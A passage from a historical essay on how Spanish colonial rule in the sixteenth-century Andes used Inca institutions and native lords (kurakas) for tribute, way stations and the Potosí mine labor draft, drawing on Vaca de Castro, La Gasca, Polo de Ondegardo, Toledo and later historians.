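Even before Pizarro left Cajamarca, the kuraka, or lord, of Hatun Xauxa in the Mantaro valley was filling Spanish orders. He sent 271 porters to Cajamarca with supplies and later provided 452 people at Bonbón, on the road south, to serve the Spaniards and carry their loads. His khipu keepers recorded everything, down to two new blankets and twenty pairs of sandals. Khipu Field Guide's *Khipu Recitation* reproduces part of the account as a Spanish scribe wrote it. Lords of the valley presented such records around 1560 to show how much they had done for the Crown, so they had good reason to leave nothing out.

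### Giving orders through an Inca

At first the Spaniards could also use the top of the old hierarchy. The captive Atahualpa ordered his own ransom, and officials hundreds of kilometers away stripped the temples and sent him the gold. After Pizarro executed Atahualpa and the first replacement died, Pizarro put Manco, a son of Huayna Capac, on the throne. *The Last Four Incas* dates the ceremony to 1534 and calls it a farce. Manco took his instructions from Pizarro, but lords who might have ignored a Spaniard sent warriors and porters when an Inca asked for them.

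In 1536 Manco slipped out of Cuzco and used the same authority to raise an army, which besieged the Spaniards there for most of a year. When the siege failed he withdrew and founded the court at Vilcabamba.

Manco's half-brother Paullu was safer for the Spaniards to work with. Paullu had gone with Pizarro's partner, Diego de Almagro, on an expedition to Chile, and persuaded lords along the way to supply food and porters. Almagro gave him Manco's title in 1537. Paullu then kept on good terms with whichever Spaniards were winning, became a Christian, and lived off his own encomienda until he died in 1549. By then the encomenderos dealt directly with the kurakas and had little need for an Inca ruler.

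### The Spaniard, the kuraka and the household

*Colonial Organization of Mine Labour in Charcas (Present-Day Bolivia) and Its Consequences* (Gil Montero and Zagalsky, 2016) divides this system into two relations. The first was between the kuraka and whoever received the tribute or labor, which could be a Spaniard, the Church or the Crown. The second was between the kuraka and his people, and was still based on reciprocity, the older exchange of work for food, land and protection. People went to the mines or the coca fields because their own lord sent them.

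Suppose an encomendero in Cuzco wanted twenty men to herd his cattle for two months. His steward would tell the kuraka to supply them, and the kuraka would call men up from the ayllus in rotation, as he had for the Inca. According to Dispossessions in the Americas, a University of Pennsylvania project, encomenderos used this rotating labor for household service and for their families' businesses.

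The encomendero could jail a kuraka who refused, or back a rival for his position. But he needed a lord whom people would obey, since he could not have called up the twenty men himself. His arrangement with the kuraka therefore depended on the kuraka's relationship with his people, which the encomendero did nothing to maintain. A kuraka still had to feed the people who worked for him, and every load of maize that went to the encomendero's house left him less to feed them with.

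The encomienda also deprived some lords of the land that had supported their generosity. Warm valleys supplied the highlands with maize and coca, and the farmers there were often the highland lords' yana, or detached servants. *Transiciones hacia el sistema colonial andino* (Assadourian 1994) describes how Spaniards in the 1540s split many of these valleys from the highland lordships and granted them as separate encomiendas. A lord near Lake Titicaca could lose his coca, and the maize for his beer, even if no Spaniard interfered with his home district. Cortés had divided lordships in Mexico too, but the main loss there was tribute from outlying towns, whereas an Andean community could lose part of its own food supply.

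Gil Montero and Zagalsky argue that commoners kept meeting these obligations because in return they kept their land and their own government. The anthropologist Tristan Platt called this arrangement a pact. The idea of a pact helps explain why a community might accept heavy obligations to stay together, but the word makes the arrangement sound more equal than it was.

### Servants without a kuraka

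All 271 porters from Hatun Xauxa stayed with Pizarro's soldiers as yanaconas, the Spanish form of the Quechua plural of yana. The khipu account does not show how many wanted to stay. Either way, their kuraka permanently lost 271 workers he had lent for one journey.

Under the Incas, the children of a yana, or servant, inherited his position. The Spaniards kept this category and greatly enlarged it. Gil Montero and Zagalsky describe colonial yanaconas as having no community land and recognizing no kuraka. The largest group lived on Spanish farms. Others served in Spaniards' houses, worked in mines, or belonged to the Church or the Crown, and a few, mostly in towns, worked for themselves. Mexico had nothing comparable on that scale.

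A yanacona owed no share of his old community's tribute and took no turn in its labor. The Crown did not make yanaconas pay tribute until 1566, and most avoided it even then. As encomenderos demanded more, some commoners escaped these demands by becoming yanaconas, and each one who did left more work for those who stayed.

Yanaconas were often the only native labor available to a Spaniard without an encomienda. He gave them orders himself, which was direct rule on the scale of a household or a farm. He also had to feed and house them, and he could never have managed a whole province that way.

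### The roads after the Inca

The Inca roads had made the conquest easier. Pizarro's men marched along them to Cajamarca and slept in walled Inca compounds on the way. In the following decade, Spanish and native armies burned tambos (way stations) to slow their enemies, and Manco's forces cut causeways and bridges.

Cristóbal Vaca de Castro, a judge the king had sent to govern Peru, traveled from Quito to Cuzco, a distance he put at 400 leagues (over 2,000 kilometers), and found most of the villages and tambos along the route empty or burned. In May 1543 he issued rules for the tambos, which Peru's Ministry of Culture republished in 2018 as *Ordenanzas de tambos*. He thought war had reduced the native population most, but he also blamed the loads that Spaniards made people carry. Under the Incas, he wrote, a porter handed his load to someone else at the next tambo or found food in its storehouse.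 Now porters carried their own food on top of the load, and often walked for days before they reached an inhabited place.

Vaca de Castro's remedy was to restore the Inca system, since he saw no better plan. He ordered every village that had served a tambo in Huayna Capac's time to serve it again. He then listed the main roads stage by stage and named the villages responsible for each stop.

The list shows how far the encomienda had broken up the Inca arrangement. The first stop south of Cuzco had been Mohina, but it had burned down and had no water, so Vaca de Castro moved the stop to Quispicancha. The villages that had to serve there belonged to five different encomenderos and the Church. Chungara, near Lake Titicaca, had long stood empty, and sixty of its former residents had to return from two villages that now paid tribute to a different Spaniard. An Inca governor could have given all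 of these people one order, but Vaca de Castro had to make each encomendero responsible for his own.

He gave the encomenderos sixty days to staff the tambos and stock them with food, water, firewood and fodder, and four months to rebuild the houses and repair the roads and bridges. They had to use braided rope for the bridges where the Incas had. An encomendero who missed the first deadline owed 300 pesos. The fine doubled after ninety days, and after four months he lost his encomienda. Spanish constables, each covering three or four tambos, were to enforce these orders at the encomenderos' expense.

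Other rules limited what a traveler could take:

| Allowed to each traveler | On horseback | On foot |
|---|---|---|
| Porters from the tambo | 5 | 3 |
| Yanaconas of his own | 4 | 2 |
| Native women to make bread | 2 | 2 |

A load could weigh at most thirty pounds (about 14 kilograms), and the porter took it only as far as the next inhabited tambo. His pay was a handful of coca or chili peppers, or some Spanish beads, because Peru had no coins yet. Vaca de Castro banned using pregnant women and nursing mothers as porters, chaining porters on the road, and locking them in stocks at night. He limited the number of yanaconas because, he said, they robbed and burned native villages even more than other travelers did.

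Sieczkowska and Amado Gonzales, in *The Ordinances of Vaca de Castro*, see these ordinances as the first regulations of native labor in Peru. Polo de Ondegardo, a royal official who later investigated Inca customs, thought they had helped. He said tambo service had been far heavier under the first Spaniards than under the Incas, until Vaca de Castro limited it.

It is less certain that Vaca de Castro restored what Huayna Capac had built. Sergio Barraza Lescano, who edited the 2018 text, argues that chroniclers wrongly took the ordinances for a faithful picture of Inca policy. In Inca times only the ruler's family, officials, armies and others on state business could use these buildings. Vaca de Castro opened them to any Spaniard on the road, which made them more like Castilian inns, but staffed through Inca labor duties. The historian María Rostworowski pointed out that his list covers only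 the roads that suited Europeans on horseback. At least one of his stops, at Chupas, was probably new.

### Who filled the storehouses

The biggest difference was who supplied the food. In 1567 the lords of Chucuito, on Lake Titicaca, told a Spanish inspector that the Inca state had supplied the food for travelers at their tambos. Under Vaca de Castro's rules the villages had to provide it. Around 1550 officials began issuing price lists so that the tambos could sell food. The list for Jauja included Castilian wine, olives and figs as well as maize, potatoes and maize beer. Native sellers had to put their earnings into their community's chest. Chacaltana Cortez reports that tambo workers in Chucuito received little or no pay.

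Some storehouses stayed in use for years after the conquest. Polo de Ondegardo recalled that a royal army camped in the Jauja valley for seven weeks in the late 1540s and lived on more than 15,000 fanegas of stored maize (over 800,000 liters). Some of the maize was two years old and some was four, so if he remembered correctly, people there were still filling storehouses a decade after the Inca government had gone. He did not explain on whose orders.

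The storehouses could not keep feeding armies unless someone refilled them. After the conquest nobody had a settled right to the state fields that had supplied them, and both native lords and Spaniards claimed some of the land. Philip II eventually declared all land his own, as Assadourian recounts, and made money by confirming Spaniards' possession of part of it. Meanwhile, maize that might once have gone into a local storehouse went to an encomendero's house in town, and little of it came back.

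People still maintained the roads, but only under pressure. In 1552 the viceroy, Antonio de Mendoza, who had come from Mexico, again had to order those around Trujillo to mend their roads, bridges and tambos "as in the time of the Inca".

Communities also disputed who had to serve. In 1567, those in Huamachuco, in the northern highlands, asked a royal judge for new rules, hoping to reduce the work. Of the district's nine tambos, the two busiest had thirty workers each and the others had ten each, so the district needed 130 people at any one time. Under the 1543 rules, two men on horseback could have taken every worker at one of the smaller tambos. People from the warm valleys complained that they fell ill when they had to serve in the cold.

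Near Arequipa, the kuraka of Sihuas sued in 1557 because the Cabana people had stopped sending workers to his tambo. The Cabana lord replied that the encomendero had sold the tambo to another Spaniard, who ran it as a shop. The Cabana lord won, partly because natives did not owe turns of labor to a private business. In a longer case south of Lake Titicaca, the lords of one half of the Pacajes people demanded help from the other half. They appealed to Inca custom, telling the Spanish court that they had received this help in Huayna Capac's time. They lost, and the court made their own people serve in the other half's tambos.

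### The revolt against the New Laws

The wars that wrecked the roads began as a quarrel between Pizarro and Almagro. Morales Cama (2018), in *El virrey Blasco Núñez Vela, los encomenderos y los gastos*, writes that the division of Atahualpa's ransom worsened the quarrel. Pizarro's side executed Almagro in 1538, Almagro's followers murdered Pizarro in 1541, and Vaca de Castro defeated them in 1542.

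Blasco Núñez Vela, the first viceroy, arrived in 1544 to enforce the New Laws of 1542. The ban on inheriting encomiendas threatened every encomendero's family. Another clause immediately took encomiendas from anyone who had played a leading part in the fighting between Pizarro and Almagro, and few important men in Peru had stayed out of it. The encomenderos chose Gonzalo Pizarro, Francisco's brother, to lead them. The judges of the new audiencia arrested the viceroy and put him on a ship. He escaped and raised an army, but Gonzalo's forces killed him near Quito in January 1546.

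Charles V had given way on inheritance a few months earlier. He then sent Pedro de la Gasca, a priest and lawyer, without an army but with power to pardon rebels and grant encomiendas. Encomenderos who had rebelled to keep their grants could now keep them by changing sides, and most did. Gonzalo's men deserted him outside Cuzco in April 1548, and La Gasca had him beheaded. La Gasca gave the dead rebels' encomiendas to men who had joined the king in time.

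So the Crown recovered Peru by leaving the encomienda in place. In Garfias and Sellars's account of Mexico, the king tolerated encomenderos as long as removing them risked a revolt. That account fits Peru in the 1540s even better.

The natives supplied porters and food for these wars, and many died in them. Assadourian published two counts of adult male commoners, both from a document by the encomenderos' spokesman, Antonio de Ribera. The first, which Francisco Pizarro ordered in 1540, came to 1,550,000. La Gasca's inspectors, who began work in 1548, found 243,000, or 84 percent fewer, and Ribera blamed the civil wars. Assadourian also thinks that historians have made too much of epidemics and too little of war, but he could not believe that the population fell so far in eight or nine years. He suspects that Pizarro's men did little counting and took their figure largely from the last Inca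 khipu. The 84 percent decline would then have begun before 1530, with the war between Atahualpa and Huascar. It would also be close to the 81.5 percent decline he found among the Huanca people of the Mantaro valley, whose land lay on the main road between Cuzco and the north.

### The first assessments

Before La Gasca's inspections, an encomendero in Peru could demand whatever he thought his kuraka could deliver, much as in Mexico before the 1530s. Some asked for silver from people without mines or for pigs from people who kept none. Encomenderos who wanted cloth usually left the weavers to find their own wool, whereas the Incas had supplied it.

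In 1549 La Gasca's inspectors asked the lords of each district what they had given the Inca and what they could give now. The lords of the Chupachu, near Huánuco, offered a list of goods and services for their encomendero and said they could supply it without hardship. The two inspectors thought the offer was too low and advised that the Chupachu could give all of it immediately and much more later. When an inspector returned in 1562, the lords gave a different account from the one recorded in 1549. Both sides knew that the answers would set the tribute, so neither account is neutral.

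La Gasca's advisers turned the reports into the first general schedule of tribute for Peru. A typical assessment included silver, cloth, maize, hens and labor. For the first time a kuraka could point to a written limit. But the schedule recorded what people could pay in 1549, and the population kept falling. In 1561 Hernando Maquiriqui, acting for another Huánuco lord, sued the encomendero Juan Sánchez Falcón, who was still trying to collect tribute under La Gasca's first assessment. The case ran until 1568, according to the archive's entry for *Autos seguidos por los Yachas y mitmas de Huánuco*, and its file includes the inspection of 1562.

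The assessments also still included labor as part of the tribute, just as the king was banning that practice. When the audiencia tried to enforce his ban, the encomendero Francisco Hernández Girón led a revolt in 1553, which royal forces put down the following year.

### What the inspectors heard in Huánuco and Chucuito

The Huánuco testimony is unusually fresh. Culagovski (1978) points out in *La visitación de los Chupachu y la unidad doméstica andina* that the Chupachu resisted the Spaniards for about ten years, so in 1562 they had been under Spanish rule for only twenty years. World History Commons' *Report from the General Inspection of the Chupaychu* translates their 1549 list of what they had owed the Inca, which they read cord by cord from a khipu.

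About 330 of the nearly 4,000 people on the list waited on Huayna Capac or guarded the bodies and weapons of rulers. Another 500 went to war alongside the Inca, and 500 planted crops and did other work without leaving home. The conquest ended many of these duties, since there were no more royal mummies to guard or walls to build for the Inca in Cuzco. A Chupachu family could have been better off if the Spaniards had not replaced these duties with new ones.

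Some duties continued in a heavier form. A witness in 1562 said his people had once served at a tambo called Tanbo, on the main highland road, but now served at Ambo, at the entrance to their own valley, which he considered more work. Tanbo was six days away for a loaded porter, so he may have meant that they now had to carry travelers' goods the whole distance between the two.

Chucuito, the home of the Lupaqa, was much larger. The Lupaqa numbered 20,000 households in the last Inca khipu, according to Dispossessions in the Americas. They also had two colonies on the Pacific side of the mountains and five on the eastern side. The Crown kept Chucuito for itself from the beginning, so the Lupaqa never had an encomendero there.

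| Lupaqa of Chucuito | Under the Inca | Under Spain, around 1567 |
|---|---|---|
| People liable | 20,000 households | About 15,000 tributaries |
| Main dues | Soldiers, builders and servants, with some goods | 22,000 pesos of silver a year |
| Where many went to serve | Cuzco and the frontiers | Potosí, about 500 men a year |
| Who supplied the tambos | The Inca state | The Lupaqa |

The silver came to about a peso and a half per tributary, not much more than a married man owed in Mexico at the time. Chucuito had no significant silver mines, so its kurakas sent the 500 men, about one tributary in thirty, to earn the money at Potosí, where Spaniards had begun mining in 1545. The kurakas chose the men, and relatives at home worked the men's fields while they were away. The arrangement followed Inca practice except in its purpose, which was to sell labor to strangers and hand over the wages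 as tribute.

Early Spanish rule was comparatively light in Chucuito. Its liable population seems to have fallen by about a quarter since the last Inca count, far less than in the Mantaro valley, and it owed tribute only to the king. Even so, Assadourian judges that Spaniards exploited Andean people much more harshly in the sixteenth century than they did the Nahuas of central Mexico.

### Two offers for Peru

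In the mid-1550s the encomenderos sent Antonio de Ribera to Europe to offer the Crown 7.6 million pesos for the right to hold their encomiendas forever and to appoint the judges who tried natives. A group of kurakas, with help from friars, offered 100,000 pesos more than any sum the encomenderos could propose if the king would abolish the encomienda and recognize them as the lords of the country. The kurakas already collected the tribute, and they proposed to keep doing so without encomenderos above them. Probably neither side could have raised the money, and the Crown accepted neither offer.

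Lope García de Castro, who governed Peru from 1564, began appointing royal officials called corregidores over native districts in the countryside in 1565, despite protests from encomenderos and kurakas. Rowe (1957) notes that he also began moving scattered households into towns, but only on a small scale. Most tribute still went through a kuraka to an encomendero when Francisco de Toledo arrived as viceroy in 1569.

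## Viceroy Toledo's reforms, 1569 to 1581: resettlement, silver tribute and the Potosí labor draft

Francisco de Toledo took office as viceroy of Peru in 1569, when the king was deep in debt and Peru's silver output was falling. The miners of Potosí had used up the richest ore during the 1560s. Over the next twelve years Toledo had inspectors count the native people, ordered them into new towns, demanded most of their tribute in silver, and set up a yearly labor draft for Potosí. He needed Andean lords to carry out much of this, so he had to decide how much of the Inca order to keep.

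### Polo de Ondegardo's case for Inca custom

Toledo asked for advice from Polo de Ondegardo, who had spent more than twenty years as a judge, inspector and governor in Cuzco and Charcas (roughly modern Bolivia). Polo replied with *Notables daños de no guardar a los indios sus fueros* ("Notable harms of not respecting the Indians' own laws"), which he finished on 26 June 1571. He wrote that theologians had already ruled that Spaniards must respect native customs unless they conflicted with natural law. He admitted that he and other judges had at first decided native lawsuits wrongly because they did not know those customs.

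For example, a Spaniard who wanted a field only had to prove in court that it had belonged to the Inca or the Sun. Polo objected that such fields belonged to the villages, which had farmed them for the state as a form of tribute. A village that lost its field and still owed tribute to an encomendero was paying tribute twice.

Polo also objected to the food tribute. He pointed out that the Incas had excused the old, the sick and widows from work on the state's fields, and had taken nothing from anyone's own harvest. Spanish officials instead demanded a fixed quantity of food. On the high plateau around Lake Titicaca, where by Polo's account three harvests in five failed, an old woman who dug up two fanegas of potatoes (about 110 liters) could lose all of them. He proposed fixing the amount of seed a community had to sow for its encomendero, who would then share the loss in a bad year.

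Polo's strongest argument was about administration. In a district of a thousand tributaries, an official who needed workers had to speak to only two or three lords, who could find out within an hour which group had failed to send its men and correct the problem within another hour. If Spaniards worked from a register of individuals, a whole town council could spend a year looking for the missing men. Way stations, bridges, churches and the supply of labor to Spanish cities all depended on the lords' method. Polo warned Toledo against taxing each man separately and releasing him from his lord's authority once he had paid. He wrote that a year of this would ruin the country and that another twenty would not repair it.

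Toledo did not think the lords were honest. They demanded oversized fields and extra servants, and raised a thousand pesos for lawsuits worth less than a hundred. His remedy was to set how much each lord could take, as the Franciscans had proposed in Mexico in 1554.

Polo also had money at stake, because he was an encomendero and lived on tribute that native lords collected. Sosa Miatello (2000) points out in *No innovar el orden andino según el licenciado Polo* that Polo criticized the coca business for harming native workers and later accepted an encomienda of coca growers. He also supported making encomiendas permanent, which would have changed Andean custom much more than most of the changes he warned about. He idealized the Incas too, writing that their stores had prevented all hunger in a country where so many harvests failed. But his point about the hour and the year does not depend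 on his motives, and Toledo largely accepted it in his own arrangements for tribute and labor.

### Toledo's use of Inca "tyranny"

Toledo wanted to prove that the Incas had been tyrants. Spain's medieval law code, following Aristotle, defined a tyrant as someone who seized power by force or fraud and ruled for his own benefit. Such a ruler kept his subjects afraid, poor and suspicious of one another, and occupied them with endless public works. If the Incas fitted this description, they had never been lawful kings, and Spain had not taken Peru from its rightful rulers. Toledo was answering Bartolomé de las Casas and others who said that the Spaniards were the tyrants.

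Mumford (2011), in *Francisco de Toledo, admirador y émulo de la «tiranía» inca*, describes the investigation, in which two of Toledo's senior officials questioned native witnesses in several provinces. Nearly all the witnesses agreed that the Incas had ruled by conquest, but they also volunteered that the Incas had been generous in victory and that people had grown attached to them. In June 1571 the officials also began asking whether the Incas had kept people constantly at work, and whether this was the best way to govern them. Inca nobles and other local lords replied that commoners had too little understanding to manage without a guardian. The lords were the obvious candidates to be those guardians, so their answers are weak evidence about commoners.

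On 1 March 1572 Toledo sent the results to Philip II. As evidence of tyranny, he wrote that the Incas had made local lords their dependent agents and had invented useless work, such as moving rivers and building long walls, to keep their subjects busy. In the same letter he urged the king to appoint the lords in the same way and to keep the natives working, even if it seemed to violate their liberty. That October he told an ally at court that Spaniards needed to learn what Andean people "must fear in order to be governed".

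Mumford does not attribute this to simple hypocrisy. Aristotle had also written that lawful kings among barbarians resembled tyrants, because their subjects were servile by nature. A Spaniard who saw Andean people this way could deny the Incas' right to rule and still think they had governed properly.

Polo and Toledo both appealed to Inca precedent and compared the natives to children. Polo defended the lords, communal tribute and, indirectly, his own income by citing limits he believed the Incas had observed. Toledo was more interested in how much the Incas had been able to demand, which helped him justify Spanish sovereignty and forced labor.

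### The general inspection and the new towns

Toledo's inspectors began work in 1570 and took about five years. They recorded the people and resources of each district, set its tribute and chose sites for new towns. Minpaku, Japan's National Museum of Ethnology, describes a final census of 1.4 million people in more than 850 towns, an average of roughly 1,600 each.

Each town was a reducción, with streets laid out on a grid. Officials brought in families from scattered hamlets, often by force. By Gil Montero and Zagalsky's count, the program affected more than a million people. The Spaniards wanted to teach them Christianity and make them live like European townspeople. They also found it much easier to collect tribute and call up workers from one town than from forty hamlets.

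The new towns kept some of the old social order. According to *Resettlement*, a study of the program's documents, members of an ayllu, or kin group, settled together and appeared together on the tax roll. The hereditary lord now shared power with a council of elected commoners, whose offices were supposed to rotate among the ayllus. Each town also had a patron saint and a religious brotherhood to celebrate the saint's day.

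Residents had a collective right to the land around the town and owed tribute and labor in return. Dispossessions in the Americas concludes that Toledo did not seize native land on a massive scale. But he helped break up the large lordships around and south of Lake Titicaca, whose people had lived in scattered settlements. A household that had to live in a single town would have struggled to tend distant fields at other altitudes.

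Toledo could claim an Inca precedent even for resettlement. Polo wrote that after each conquest the Incas had first gathered people into villages, and Pedro Sarmiento de Gamboa, who wrote a history of the Incas for Toledo, said much the same. Neither made clear why so many people were living in scattered hamlets in 1570. People may have drifted back, or the Incas may never have resettled most of them. Polo favored bringing people together but thought it would take a long time.

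The crowding may have led to more deaths. Gil Montero (2011), in *Free and Unfree Labour in the Colonial Andes*, argues that resettlement and labor migration helped epidemics spread, and cites an outbreak of measles and smallpox that reached Cuzco in 1585. She reports that some scholars place the worst population loss after Toledo's reforms. Assadourian dates much more of the loss to the wars before 1550.

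### Tribute in silver

Andean people paid heavy tribute even before Toledo. Gil Montero estimates that it came to five or six pesos a head under Pedro de la Gasca's assessments of about 1550, counting both goods and silver, compared with about two in Mexico. Toledo raised the total and demanded most of it in money.

Officials calculated the tribute each community owed from its number of men aged 18 to 50, but the lord still had to collect and deliver it. This was a compromise with Polo's advice, because Toledo had the men registered and taxed by the head, as Polo had feared, but paying did not release them from their lord.

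Toledo also made yanaconas, servants without a community, pay tribute in practice as well as in law. Many encomiendas were also expiring, and their tribute went to the king. Before Toledo, native tribute had supplied only 13 percent of the royal treasury's income at Potosí. Tribute rose sharply under him, even though the population was shrinking.

A farmer who grew potatoes had to sell something to get silver. He could take food or cloth to a mining town, if he had llamas to carry it, or he could go there and work. A community could also send a few people to earn the silver for everyone, as Chucuito did. Polo wrote that the people of Achacache, near Lake Titicaca, had done this since about 1550. They owed 7,000 pesos a year and had about 2,000 tributaries, or three and a half pesos each. They sent seventy or eighty men with their wives to Porco, an old Inca silver mine near Potosí, and these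 men paid the whole sum, nearly 90 pesos each.

The lord of Achacache was supposed to rotate the men but had not done so for more than fifteen years. When he tried to bring them home, they went to court to stay. They had children born at the mines, ate better there, and were owed money. The lord replied that others deserved a turn at the profits. The judges let the men stay until the next general inspection. Polo chose the case to support his argument, and other crews may have fared much worse. But at least some Andean people had found a mining town worth staying in before Toledo set up his draft.

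Native workers at Potosí had earned well partly because they controlled the refining. In the first decades, they smelted rich ore in small wind furnaces called huayras. To extract silver from poorer ore, workers had to crush it and mix it with mercury. Toledo promoted this method in the 1570s. It required water-powered mills, artificial lakes to drive them, and large amounts of heavy, unskilled labor. The Spaniards who paid for the mills wanted that labor cheaply.

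### How the Potosí draft worked

Andean lords were already supplying workers for Potosí before Toledo's reforms. In the late 1540s the lords of Macha, in Charcas, kept 600 men there for their encomendero. Every Saturday each man gave his lord a mark of silver (about 230 grams). The lords passed on 500 marks and kept the rest to cover men who were sick or had gone home, and to feed the workers and the headmen.

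Toledo turned this kind of arrangement into a state system. It covered sixteen highland provinces between Cuzco and the southern border of modern Bolivia. Each province had to send between 13 and 17 percent of its tributaries to Potosí every year, and each man, called a mitayo, served for one year. About 9,500 men went in 1573 and about 11,000 in 1575. From 1578 until the 1680s the official total was around 14,000, although far fewer men came as the seventeenth century went on.

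Bigelow (2023), in *Knowledge Production and Forced Labor*, puts the number of men living in the area at about 91,000. The 14,000 drafted were a little over 15 percent of them, so a man could expect to serve about one year in seven. Some of the first arrivals walked more than 1,000 kilometers, which took over twenty days. Many brought their wives and children, whom officials did not count.

Toledo made native captains responsible for getting the men to Potosí and keeping them there. These posts were prestigious at first. Under the rules, a third of the men worked each week while the others rested, which gave the industry roughly 4,700 drafted workers at a time. On Monday mornings officials distributed them among 234 mines and refineries, about twenty to each.

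The government fixed pay at 3.5 reales for ore cutters, 3 for ore carriers and 2.75 for refinery workers (eight reales made a peso). Bigelow gives these as weekly wages, but Gil Montero and Zagalsky report that officials originally set the pay by the day. A daily rate fits later evidence better, since six days at 3.5 reales comes to 21, close to the 24 reales a week that a drafted ore cutter earned in the seventeenth century.

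A community could also pay a fixed sum for each man it did not send. The mine owner was then supposed to hire a substitute, but some owners kept the money.

The Crown organized all this but did not own the mines. It gained through the royal fifth, a tax on the silver that private owners produced. Philip II reckoned that one mine worker brought in more money than twenty tributaries did. According to Kendall Brown's encyclopedia article *Mita*, Toledo set up the draft without royal approval because the Crown had moral doubts about forced labor, though it was willing to profit from it. He organized another large draft for the mercury mines at Huancavelica, in central Peru, and officials sometimes assigned drafted men to towns and textile workshops.

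### An illustration: one community's quota

Suppose a community has 700 tributaries and owes the highest rate, 17 percent. Each year it sends 119 men. About 40 work in any given week, and the other 79 are off duty. If the lord rotates the men fairly, each goes once every six years.

If epidemics and flight then cut the community to 350 tributaries while the quota stays at 119, the community must send 34 percent of its men each year, and each man's turn comes about every three years.

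| Illustration | Before the loss | After the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Tributaries | 700 | 350 |
| Men owed each year | 119 | 119 |
| Share of tributaries | 17% | 34% |
| Years between turns | About 6 | About 3 |
| Men left at home | 581 | 231 |

If the lord can find only sixty men, he owes money for the other 59. In the seventeenth century a hired ore cutter earned about ten pesos a week and a drafted one earned three. About twenty of the missing men would have been on duty at any one time. If the mine owners still pay three pesos for each of those twenty places, the community has to pay the other seven. That is 140 pesos a week, or more than 7,000 a year. Each of the 290 men who have not gone to Potosí would owe about 25 pesos a year on top of his tribute. A man who expects this bill has a good reason to move away, and if he does, each of those who stay owes more.

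Polo had described the same weakness in the way lords divided tribute. Each group within a district owed a fixed fraction, such as a fifth or a tenth, under an old Inca scheme. When disease or Spanish expeditions took more people from one group than another, the lords kept the same fractions because they thought an Inca rule could not be changed. Polo advised officials to correct the shares in their new inspections. Toledo's inspectors based the first quotas on a fresh count, but the quotas could stay fair only if officials kept repeating the count.

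### What the home communities paid for

Dispossessions in the Americas estimates that a drafted worker cost a mine owner about a third as much as a hired one. At seventeenth-century rates for ore cutters, an owner with twenty drafted men saved 140 pesos a week.

The draft wage was too low to support a man and his family in Potosí. Families brought much of their food with them, and relatives looked after their fields while they were away. Their home community had raised the man to the age of 18, and it supported the family when they returned or when he was too sick to work. Communities hundreds of kilometers from the mines therefore subsidized silver production.

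The mitayo also had to buy the candles he used underground and contribute to the hospital and the salaries of his captain and royal officials. Tribute was a larger expense, which Gil Montero and Zagalsky estimate took almost 90 percent of his income. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the official wages. An ore cutter who worked six days a week for seventeen weeks would have earned about 45 pesos, so his tribute would have been about 40, several times what La Gasca's assessors had expected from one man. Perhaps mitayos also paid tribute for relatives, or worked fewer days than the rules specified.

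Either way, few mitayos could afford to rest for two weeks out of three. Many hired themselves out in their free weeks at the higher market wage, sometimes in the same mines. Their wives traded in the city's markets, and some men sold a little of the ore they had dug. Assadourian estimated that hired workers made up 70 percent of Potosí's labor force around 1600 and drafted workers 30 percent. But many of the hired workers were mitayos in their weeks off, so the draft also supplied much of the mine owners' hired labor.

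### The mit'a and the mita compared

| | Inca mit'a | Potosí mita |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Farming, building, weaving and war for the state and its gods | Silver for private mine and mill owners, with a fifth for the Crown |
| What the worker received | Food and drink during his turn, and a continuing right to community land | A low money wage, and a continuing right to community land |
| Distance | Often near home, but sometimes to Cuzco or a far frontier | To Potosí for a year, in some cases over 1,000 kilometers |
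| Money | None | Wages, silver tribute and payments for substitutes |
| Who bore a shortfall | In principle the state, from its stores | The community, its lord and its captain |

The greatest change was in what workers received for their labor. The Inca state fed them without drawing on their families' own supplies. At Potosí they were paid in money, but they spent it on expenses that the Inca state would have covered or that had not existed before.

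The Inca had also handled shortfalls differently. Polo wrote that Inca governors reported each district's births and deaths to Cuzco every year, so the state had the information to adjust its demands. The state also took the loss when its own fields failed. Polo relied on Inca nobles and khipu keepers, who had reason to make their ancestors look fair. Toledo's system had no such yearly revision, and it set a price for every man who failed to appear.

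The Inca and Spanish systems differed less in how far they sent workers, because the Chupachu had already traveled as far as Quito and mined gold for the Incas. The Spanish draft was new in sending so many people to a single mining town every year.

### An Inca institution or a new one

Historians disagree about how much it means that the Spanish labor draft shared the Inca name, mita. According to Bigelow, Josep Barnadas saw no relation between the two systems, while Peter Bakewell took it as a sign of some real continuity that Quechua-speaking miners themselves had used the old word for the new draft. Bigelow mostly sides with Barnadas. She thinks the Spaniards borrowed very loosely, and that workers who at first saw a resemblance would soon have realized the systems were different. Gil Montero instead describes the mita as an Inca system that the Spaniards adapted and expanded.

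Dispossessions in the Americas suggests a specific model for Toledo's labor draft, Huayna Capac's maize scheme in the Cochabamba valley. That scheme had about 13,500 workers, almost as many as the draft. The similar size is probably a coincidence, since Toledo started with 9,500 men and took five years to reach 14,000. The methods are more alike, because both rulers required many separate peoples to send workers to one place through their own lords.

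Observers at the time thought drafted men got 30 to 50 percent more done than hired men, who earned at least twice as much. Bakewell wondered whether some of the old Inca discipline survived in the draft. Another historian, Kris Lane, has a simpler explanation, that owners could more easily abuse men who had no right to leave. The reports are not enough to settle the matter, but Lane's explanation fits the low wages and the captains' duty to keep the men in Potosí.

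Barnadas and Bigelow are right about what the mita was for. Inca labor turns had not supplied private businesses with workers for less than the market wage, because the Inca had no private mines of this kind and no wages. But there is a strong case for continuity in recruitment, because Toledo staffed his new institution with the lords who had run the old one. A man from a village near Lake Titicaca went to Potosí because his lord told him that his turn had come, just as his grandfather had gone to work for the Inca. Toledo had no other way to get 14,000 men there every year. He did not have enough officials to find them, and the yanaconas, who had no lord to call them up, took no part in the draft. In northern Mexico, where there were no such lords, the Spaniards had been unable to set up a mine draft.

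Communities also cooperated to keep their land, under what Tristan Platt calls a pact. He describes the mita as "voluntary unfree labour" because communities accepted a duty that individual men could not refuse. In 1977 he watched a village festival in Bolivia where a man playing a mitayo, or draft laborer, rode in with "documents" in his hat. Villagers told Platt that their ancestors had earned the rights to their land by "eating earth" in the mills of Potosí. Four centuries of retelling could have softened the memory, and these villagers were descended from people who had stayed in the community rather than flee the draft.

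## The Andes, 1600 to the nineteenth century: evasion, revolt and abolition

By 1600 the refiners of Potosí had used up the heaps of discarded ore that had made the first years of the mercury process so profitable. Mine owners now needed drafted men mostly to haul fresh ore up from deep tunnels, and conditions got worse as profits fell. Many men stayed away, but the draft lasted more than two centuries because the kurakas found other ways to meet their quotas and the mine owners could get by with these substitutes.

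### The quota and the men who came

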